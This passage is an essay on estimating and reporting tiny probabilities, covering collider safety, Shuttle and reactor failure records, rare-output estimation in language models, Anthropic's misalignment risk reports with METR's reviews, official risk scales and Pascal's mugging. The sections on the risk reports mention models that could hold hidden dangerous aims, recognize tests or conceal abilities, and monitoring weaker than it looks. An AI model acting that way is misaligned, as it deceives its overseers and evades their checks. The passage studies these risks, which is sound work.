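A second argument can also reduce the chance of error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both will fail only one time in a million, as in the last row of the table. But if the arguments are not independent, and a tenth of the flaws in the first also ruin the second, perhaps because both use the same theory, both will fail one time in 10,000 and the total rises to about one in 10 million.

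The first row shows how someone could read a very reassuring argument and still put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%. They give the argument a 1% chance of being wrong, and extinction a 10% chance if it is. That is a good reason for this person to report 0.1%, but it doesn't justify a website making someone else report 0.1% when they have allowed for error in the same way, with different numbers, and reached one in a million.

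Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average would be about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

### The particle colliders

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. A 1999 analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

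That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The general argument from cosmic rays did have a gap. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where planets have survived, so our planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so finding this flaw didn't reveal a greater danger.

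The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which Mangano co-wrote, had to deal with black holes. It combined arguments in the way Ord and colleagues recommend:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once.
2. Even if black holes were stable, the ones that cosmic rays make would have to lose their electric charge quickly to have spared the Earth so far. Physics suggests that they couldn't.
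3. Even if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument covers a case in which the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis shouldn't settle the question. They assumed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, that meant a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there was a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought a figure that low needed its own argument.

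Their conclusion depends on that last probability, and they admit that we have very little idea what it is. A reader who finds planet-eating black holes implausible on general grounds might put it at one in a million, which would bring the expected deaths below one. The formula shows that the disagreement is about this probability but doesn't settle it. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave, this is only weak evidence that it is safe.

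### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineering offers a better test, because people are still around to count the failures. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes the estimates he heard while investigating the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

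To calculate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious damage, the nuclear industry multiplies the probabilities that pumps, valves, power supplies and operators will fail. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total. Severe accidents have occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

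| Estimate | Losses to expect | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle engineers: 1 in 100 flights | 1.35 | 2 |
| Shuttle managers: 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.00135 | 2 |
| 1975 reactor study: 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | About 1 | 5 reactors, in 3 accidents |

The chance of losing at least two Shuttles was 39% if the engineers were right and less than one in a million if the managers were. Someone who was 99% confident in the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure the other 1% should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000 per flight, eleven times the managers' figure. After Challenger failed on the 25th mission, the same person should have been about 90% sure that the engineers were right.

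The reactor study did much better. Its estimate implies an 8% chance of three or more events in 20,000 reactor-years but a 0.4% chance of five or more, so how well it did depends on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three. A single tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors there, and multiplying separate probabilities is misleading when failures share a cause like this. The comparison is also rough, because the study examined American designs, not the Soviet one used at Chernobyl, and the count leaves out partial melting at some early reactors.

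No single correction factor would have fixed both estimates, because the Shuttle managers were wrong by a factor of about 1,500 and the reactor study by a factor of about five at most. Operating records are also too short to check the lowest calculated risks. Designers of some newer reactors calculate fewer than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. By the rule for events that never happen, 400 reactors would have to run for about 7,500 years (3 million reactor-years) without such an accident to support that claim.

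AI forecasters have less objective data than engineers do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing the Challenger decision with the debate about AI, calls this a difference of degree, because NASA had no large trials to draw on either and its engineers also relied on expert judgment. The difference still matters, because it took 25 flights to discredit the managers' figure, and an optimist's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can't be tested by repeated trials.

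### Estimating how often an AI model will do something rare

Researchers can calculate some small probabilities about AI, such as the chance that a language model will produce a particular output given random inputs from a specified source. If that chance is one in a billion, running the model 65,000 times will almost certainly produce no examples, just as it would if the chance were one in a trillion.

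*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two ways around this problem. One is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output likely and then corrects for having favored them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, each occurrence of the output on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the rare output. In its more elaborate form, the researchers run the model on ordinary random inputs and record the internal numbers from which it chooses its next word. They split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combine every first part with every second part. This gives them about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones, and they estimate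 the probability from the share that would lead to the rare output. The method works only if the two parts are independent, so the estimate depends on an argument for independence that could be unsound.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three very small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as computer code and Spanish words. They ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true frequencies, and chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat the best constant guess, which ordinary sampling cannot improve on at such low probabilities. The ranking was the same on four kinds of text that the researchers had set aside until the methods were final.

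They graded the estimates with a proper score that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Overestimating the true probability p tenfold gives a loss of 1.4, while underestimating it tenfold gives a loss of 6.7, however small p is. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate through a formula that can add a small constant. The constant acts as a floor, but they fitted the formula to outputs whose true probabilities they knew.

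Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give the probability of a behavior, not of a catastrophe. It applies only to the specified inputs, and someone looking for a harmful output may find an input that produces it every time. A rare output also becomes likely when a model has many users. If the chance is one in a billion per request, a model that answers a billion requests a day has a 63% chance of producing the output each day. The probability of a catastrophe then depends almost entirely on how likely such an output is to lead to mass death, which can't be measured by sampling the model's outputs.

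### How Anthropic describes its own risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it states the main conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It calls this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

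METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, agreed with the same verdict on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the fact that people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's separate claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and wrote that it would probably disagree if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

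Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* grades each step of its argument. One step concerns "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning that a model has dangerous aims across many situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against this. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" based on two of them, "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

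Combining arguments this way is reasonable to the extent that they are independent. But Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. An error on either point could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

The words also don't specify the size of the risk. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. If both think such misalignment would have a one-in-ten chance of killing 800 million people, the expected death toll is 4 million for the first reader and 80,000 for the second.

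Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in that report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that recent incidents had made it less certain. The company raised the rating to allow for the chance that its arguments are wrong, which is the adjustment Ord and colleagues recommend, though expressed in words instead of numbers.

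The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the higher rating but thinks the argument has a larger flaw. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out the dangers a company has thought of doesn't rule out the rest. The physicists at Castle Bravo made a similar mistake when they left a reaction out of their model. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had run one evaluation 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and noticed this only when it looked back after incidents at OpenAI. This makes him doubt that the company would notice other problems.

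### METR's review

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change the review's conclusions.

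Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

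The models' limited ability is a separate reason to expect no catastrophe, so Jurkovic and colleagues can agree with Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of its argument. That reason weakens as models improve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to the company's data, and it again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders could verify or refute.

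If reviewers gave numbers, readers could see how quickly such a judgment can go out of date. Suppose a reviewer gives a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that a misaligned model of its ability would cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.02%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk is 2%, a hundred times as high. If the reviewer had written only "low" the first time, readers couldn't tell how much the risk had changed.

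## How official risk reports state small probabilities

The words "low" and "very low" in an AI company's risk report have no agreed numerical meaning. Several official bodies avoid this problem by publishing a scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase or chart column. But none of the three best-known scales distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million.

| System | Lowest category | What lies below it |
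|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, 2026 | Under 0.2% in five years (two years for attacks) | Nothing, because the category runs down to zero |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | Nothing, for the same reason |
| US intelligence agencies | "Almost no chance" or "remote", 1–5% | Probabilities under 1%, which have no phrase |
| Screening of hazards at nuclear plants | About 1 in 10 million per year | Hazards that designers may leave out |

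### The UK's risk chart

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July as the public version of a classified assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks and uses five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. A 1-in-600 risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would both fall in the lowest band.

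The register used to divide low probabilities more finely. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) used a lowest band of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and a second band of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. Today's lowest band covers all of the 2012 register's lowest band and part of its second.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) plots likelihood against impact to make up for its coarse bands. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that both axes are logarithmic so that very large differences fit on one chart. Each likelihood band is about five times the one before, and the bands for deaths also rise about fivefold, from 1–8 deaths up to more than 1,000. A risk that is five times less likely but five times deadlier than another therefore sits one column to the left and one row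 up, with about the same expected deaths. This keeps a serious nuclear accident prominent on the chart even though it is in the lowest likelihood band.

The method fails in that accident's corner of the chart because both bands there are open-ended. Multiplying "under 0.2%" by "more than 1,000 deaths" gives neither a maximum nor a minimum. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 deaths would share a box with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 69 million people in the UK, although the expected deaths are 2 and 69,000. With fivefold steps, the chart would need five bands in place of its lowest likelihood band to reach one in a million, and ten in place of its highest death band to reach 8 billion deaths.

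AI extinction does not appear on the chart. The register rates "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which exclude highly unlikely versions of a risk, and the 2026 guide treats AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, which officials assess by a separate method. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked for the register to include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), the minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Yet the register defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and a sudden AI catastrophe would fit that definition. Hilton drew on interviews with twelve civil servants in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* and complained more generally that the classified assessment neglects unlikely disasters with very high impact.

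### Calibrated phrases

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the IPCC's scale. "Unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. All three ranges start at zero, so a scientist can correctly use any of them for an outcome with a probability of one in a million. If the outcome were human extinction, "exceptionally unlikely" would cover anything from zero to 80 million expected deaths.

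Advice in the same note would solve much of this problem. It tells scientists to prefer a numerical range or a full distribution when they have enough information, so a climate scientist with good evidence that an outcome has a 1 in 50,000 chance can report that number. The note also tells scientists to report the extremes, because improbable outcomes can matter a great deal, and to judge the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another.

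Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that the IPCC had not updated this framework since 2010, despite complaints that scientists applied it inconsistently. In August 2026, the IPCC sent out a first draft of the physical-science part of its next assessment for expert review (IPCC 2026).

US intelligence analysts follow *ICD 203*, a 2015 directive, since amended, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its probability scale, reproduced in *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), has seven steps, from 1–5% to 95–99%. It excludes 0% and 100% because analysts should never claim certainty. Website designers can use the same argument from humility to defend a floor, and it has the same drawback. An analyst who believes a risk is 1 in 50,000 has no term for it, and "remote", the term for the lowest step, would overstate it by a factor of at least 500. A British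 analyst could call the same risk a "remote chance", because the UK's intelligence scale defines that as 0–5%.

### What readers think the phrases mean

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

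Official numerical definitions of probability phrases help only if readers use them. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but printing the numerical range beside each probability phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

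Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people in 2019. People's interpretations of its phrases matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they had no guide to the numbers, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Neither a table that readers could click to open nor a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase made a substantial difference. Most official reports rely on something like the table, since they explain their scale once and then use the phrases alone.

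Misreading a phrase that describes a tiny probability can greatly distort a reader's estimate of the expected harm. A reader who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5% would calculate 400 million expected deaths from an extinction risk that the writer may have put at one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a phrase differently when the consequences seem larger, as they would with extinction. Giving the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", can correct the 5% reading, but it doesn't show where in that range the writer's estimate lies.

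Wording also affects whether people trust the estimate. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared terms such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends, with equivalents such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read "unlikely" thought that scientists agreed less and that the claim had less evidence. The effect held whatever people's politics or beliefs about climate change, but it was weaker when the projected values were higher than they expected. Readers may therefore think a panel is divided even when it unanimously calls AI extinction "unlikely".

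### Where regulatory cut-offs come from

Regulators also use small probabilities as cut-offs when deciding which risks to deal with. The best-known cut-off is a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of getting cancer. A 1958 US law banned food additives that cause cancer in animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock drugs if tests found no residue in the meat. As instruments became able to detect tiny traces, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how small a trace counted as none.

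In 1973 the FDA proposed a lifetime risk of one in 100 million, which the cancer researchers Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan had suggested in 1961 as a standard of "virtual safety". In 1977 it settled on one in a million. Kathryn Kelly, who traced the history of that figure in 1991, concluded that it was arbitrary and that the FDA had treated it as essentially zero.

Other authorities have not treated one in a million as a fixed cutoff for acceptable risk. At hazardous waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency starts from a target of one in a million but can accept a cleanup that leaves a risk of up to one in 10,000. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not approve a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, because the law banned cancer-causing dyes and made no exception for trivial risks.

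The cut-off also concerns the risk to one person. If a chemical exposed all 340 million Americans to a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 340 of them would get cancer from it, at different times and among many millions of other cases. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is just as dangerous to each individual, but everyone would die together. Some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people at once. In a Dutch guideline for industrial sites, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill at least ten people and 1 in a billion per year for those that kill at least a thousand, so it falls with the square of the number of deaths.

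Nuclear regulators use probability cut-offs mainly to save effort. In 1973 the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted the total chance of a serious accident to stay below one in a million per reactor per year, and the chance of any single type below one in 10 million. US guidance still uses a cut-off of about one in 10 million per year to decide which outside hazards, such as an explosion on a nearby railroad, a plant's design must withstand. Britain's nuclear regulator lets operators leave out a type of hazard if they can show it is rarer than once in 10 million years. Operators can also skip the strictest design analysis for equipment faults rarer than once in 100,000 years, but they still count those faults in the plant's total risk.

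When there are many scenarios, screening understates the total risk by leaving out every small one, whereas a floor inflates it. A hundred hazards, each just under 1 in 10 million per year, add up to almost 1 in 100,000 per year, which is almost ten times what the commission's staff wanted for all serious accidents together.

The UK's classified assessment has also had a threshold for including risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of an official guide to the assessment. Under the guide, a risk generally needs evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack qualifies if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable to it. Officials keep risks that fall short "under review" for later consideration rather than declaring their probability to be zero. The zeros in small decimals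 are also easy to miscount, and the guide converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is a hundredth of the correct figure, 0.001%.

These cut-offs settle how much work a risk gets. Whether a decision-maker may ignore a small probability altogether is a philosophical question.

### One forecast in six formats

Suppose an AI forecasting system puts the chance of human extinction from AI within five years at 1 in 50,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means 160,000 expected deaths. The funder from the earlier example can either pay for a safety program that removes a tenth of this risk or save 10,000 lives for certain. The safety program saves 16,000 lives in expectation, so it is the better choice. It remains the better choice as long as the risk is above 1 in 80,000.

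| Format | What the user sees | Expected deaths | Does it settle the funder's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor value | 0.1% | 8 million | Seems to, but the figure is 50 times too high |
| Censored report | Under 0.1% | 0 to 8 million | No |
| Power-of-ten band | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 to 800,000 | Not quite, as 1 in 80,000 is inside the band |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 | Yes |
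| Range with reasons | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 16,000 to 1.6 million | Only with an average as well |
| Conditional steps | 10%, then 1%, then 2% | 160,000 | Yes |

The funder would learn even less from the official systems. The UK's scale would report the forecast as "under 0.2%", a range that allows for up to 16 million expected deaths. Spread over five years, the forecast is about 1 in 250,000 per year. That is below the classified assessment's usual threshold for inclusion, but 40 times the level at which nuclear designers may ignore a hazard.

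The floor value leads the funder to the right choice only by luck, because the system would also show 0.1% if it had concluded that the probability was one in a million. A censored report doesn't mislead the funder in this way, and it still gives a maximum, which is sometimes enough. If the safety program removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, it would save at most 800 lives in expectation, so the funder could choose the health program without knowing anything more.

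If a forecast is reported as a power-of-ten band, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a user who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 32,000, is within a factor of 3.2 of the forecast. "1 in X" gives the forecast itself, but doesn't show whether it came from a month of research or a guess.

A range can show that difference, especially if it comes with reasons. The system might report a probability of 1 in 500,000 if tests of AI models catch nearly all dangerous behavior, and 1 in 5,000 if they miss most of it. But expected deaths should be calculated from the average of the plausible probabilities, not the middle one. If 1 in 500,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 are equally plausible, their average is about 1 in 13,500, which implies 592,000 expected deaths, while the middle value implies 160,000. A system that publishes a range therefore needs to publish the average too,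 and label each figure.

Splitting a forecast into conditional steps lets the user change one part of it. In this example, there is a 10% chance that a very capable AI has dangerous aims that nobody notices, a 1% chance that such an AI tries to kill everyone, and a 2% chance that the attempt succeeds. If new tests raise the first figure to 20%, the overall risk doubles to 1 in 25,000. Someone considering bunkers or vaccine stockpiles can work out how much the risk would fall if they halved the last figure. A website that accepts no forecast below 0.1% could still collect all three figures.

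Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the three figures should be twice as high, the total should be eight times as high, or 1 in 6,250. The steps describe only one route to extinction, so a system that uses them has to add the probability of other routes, including an allowance for those nobody has thought of.

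## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Nuclear regulators ignore some remote hazards mainly to save work. Some philosophers would ignore a sufficiently unlikely outcome even if it were easy to take into account, because otherwise a tiny chance of an enormously valuable outcome can outweigh everything else in an expected value calculation.

### The St Petersburg game

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713 with a gambling puzzle that later writers simplified into the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so every possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected value:

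(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so someone who maximizes expected winnings should pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $16 is only about 6%. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes Bernoulli's remark that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. Bernoulli concluded that players should ignore cases with a very small probability, "although they can give a very great expectation".

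His cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued instead that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has millions, so the largest prizes are worth much less to the player than their face value. But the puzzle returns if the prizes are days of happy life and each day is as good as the last. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's answer that anyone offering the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. That answer doesn't help if the payoff depends only on a small chance that a stranger is telling the truth.

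### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding an arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

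Making the threat less believable doesn't solve the problem. Under one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. Describing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was also worried about AI, because a program that strictly maximized expected value would obey the stranger even though a person would laugh.

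*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) makes the same point with smaller numbers. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days and his loss is one, so he hands over the wallet.

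*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) gives an example in which the payoff doesn't involve magic. A stranger in a pub says that buying him a pint will help to save humanity from a deadly disease, and points out that around ten quadrillion people could still be born. If the drinker gives this story a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

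Pascal could reply that the more someone promises, the less likely they are to deliver. In Hiller and Hasan's version, he says that his chance of receiving x days of bliss is always below one in x million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for every offer of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same offer, so the expected value again has no limit. Pascal can change his formula again, but his only reason would be that he wants to keep his wallet.

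Hiller and Hasan prefer a solution that keeps standard decision theory. Other muggers, unseen and equally unlikely, might reward Pascal for refusing, and these chances offset the chance he has just heard about. This works only if the chances on the two sides balance. Someone with evidence that a particular AI system is dangerous has reason to think they don't, so this solution can't dismiss a small risk supported by evidence.

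### Why a limit seems reasonable

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that it works well in the long run, because the average result over many bets is very likely to be close to the expected one. Kosonen describes a case in which the same argument counts against maximizing expected value. Satan offers humanity a bet on a coin flip every 50 years, 20 million times. Heads brings bliss to an astronomical number of people, and tails brings everyone on Earth 50 years of torture. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one heads in all 20 million flips is one in a googolplex, a number with far more digits than the universe has atoms. If the prize is large enough, accepting every bet maximizes expected value, but the almost certain result is a billion years of torture.

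Ignoring remote chances also protects people from manipulation. *An offer you can't refuse* argues that a swindler can rearrange the preferences of anyone who follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. For example, the swindler could attach a tiny chance of a gigantic prize to whichever option the victim likes least. This doesn't work on someone who ignores tiny chances. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that people commonly ignore small risks in daily life, although the theory doesn't allow it.

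### How small is small enough?

Kosonen reports several proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk sensible people don't worry about. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought nobody worried about. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to assume that a coin won't land tails 50 times in a row.

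A player who drops every St Petersburg prize less likely than the threshold can put a sensible price on the game:

| Proposal | Threshold | Value of the St Petersburg game | A one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | About $13 | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About $17 | Ignored |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About $50 | Counted |

Under any of the three thresholds, Pascal would keep his wallet in Bostrom's story. But the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 is small enough to ignore under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, though not under Monton's.

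Monton thinks people ought to discount very small probabilities and may choose their own threshold within reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith, who calls such probabilities "rationally negligible", made the weaker claim in 2014 that people may ignore them but don't have to. He thinks the threshold can differ between situations. He also accepts that the permission to ignore them might not apply to gambles with a finite number of outcomes. If it doesn't, it covers the St Petersburg game but not a yes-or-no question about extinction.

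### What exactly to ignore

The simplest rule drops each outcome whose probability is below a threshold and rescales the others to total 100%. Kosonen calls this naive discounting. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand and the risk of extinction is 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. If an analyst splits that risk into 100 scenarios, each with a probability of one in 10,000, every scenario falls below the threshold and the expected deaths drop to zero.

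Pruss (2022) uses a lottery to show how badly ignoring small probabilities can go wrong. The lottery pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Everyone should want to play, but every outcome is unlikely enough to be ignored. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people can group neighboring outcomes before discounting them, but the result then depends on how they choose the groups. Grouping only outcomes of exactly equal value isn't enough, because extinction on one day differs slightly in value from extinction on the next, and each day's probability may be tiny even if the total is high.

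Naive discounting also treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million as worth nothing. A defender can use tiny chances to break ties, so that the ticket beats having no ticket, but Kosonen found that this doesn't always help. Suppose the threshold is 3%. One gamble has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. A better gamble has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. Dropping the $100 prizes and rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% gives expected values of $5.05 for the worse gamble and $5.00 for the better one, so the worse gamble ranks higher and there is no tie to break.

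Another version ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. It can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a random number from 1 to 100 decides three gambles:

- Gamble A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble B always pays $10.
- Gamble C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

A beats B because a 2% chance is just large enough to count. B beats C because C does better only on a 1, which is too unlikely to count. But C beats A because A does better only on a 2, which is also too unlikely to count.

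Tail discounting avoids these problems. It works like this:

1. List all the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Starting from the worst, remove outcomes until their total probability equals the threshold, taking only part of the last one if necessary.
3. Do the same from the best end.
4. Rescale what remains to 100% and calculate its expected value.

In the example with 100 scenarios, every scenario ends in extinction, so they are all at the bottom of the list. Removing the worst 0.1% of the probability leaves 0.9 percentage points of the original 1% risk. After rescaling, the expected deaths are about 72 million instead of 80 million, and splitting the risk into a million scenarios wouldn't change this result. Pruss's lottery also keeps its value, because the rule trims only the lowest and highest prizes.

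The rule still greatly reduces the weight given to risks just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1%, a risk of 0.11% counts as about 0.01%, and expected deaths fall from 8.8 million to about 800,000.

Whether tail discounting ignores a small chance of extinction also depends on where extinction ranks on the list of outcomes. For someone who counts only deaths, extinction is the worst outcome, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is ignored. But Kosonen argues that some possible futures are worse than extinction because they contain so much human and animal suffering. Someone who gives those futures a 2% chance would remove 0.1% from them and keep the full probability of extinction, however small. Tail discounting also fails to stop the mugger if Pascal already sees a fair chance of going to heaven, because the promised reward is no longer at the extreme end of his list.

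### Any threshold looks arbitrary

Under a simple cut-off at Monton's threshold, a chance of one in 2 quadrillion can outweigh any sure good if the payoff is large enough, but a slightly smaller chance is ignored. Kosonen points out that a gamble just above the threshold seems no less objectionable than one just below it. Lowering the threshold leaves the rule open to more cases of Pascal's mugging, while raising it excludes more ordinary risks.

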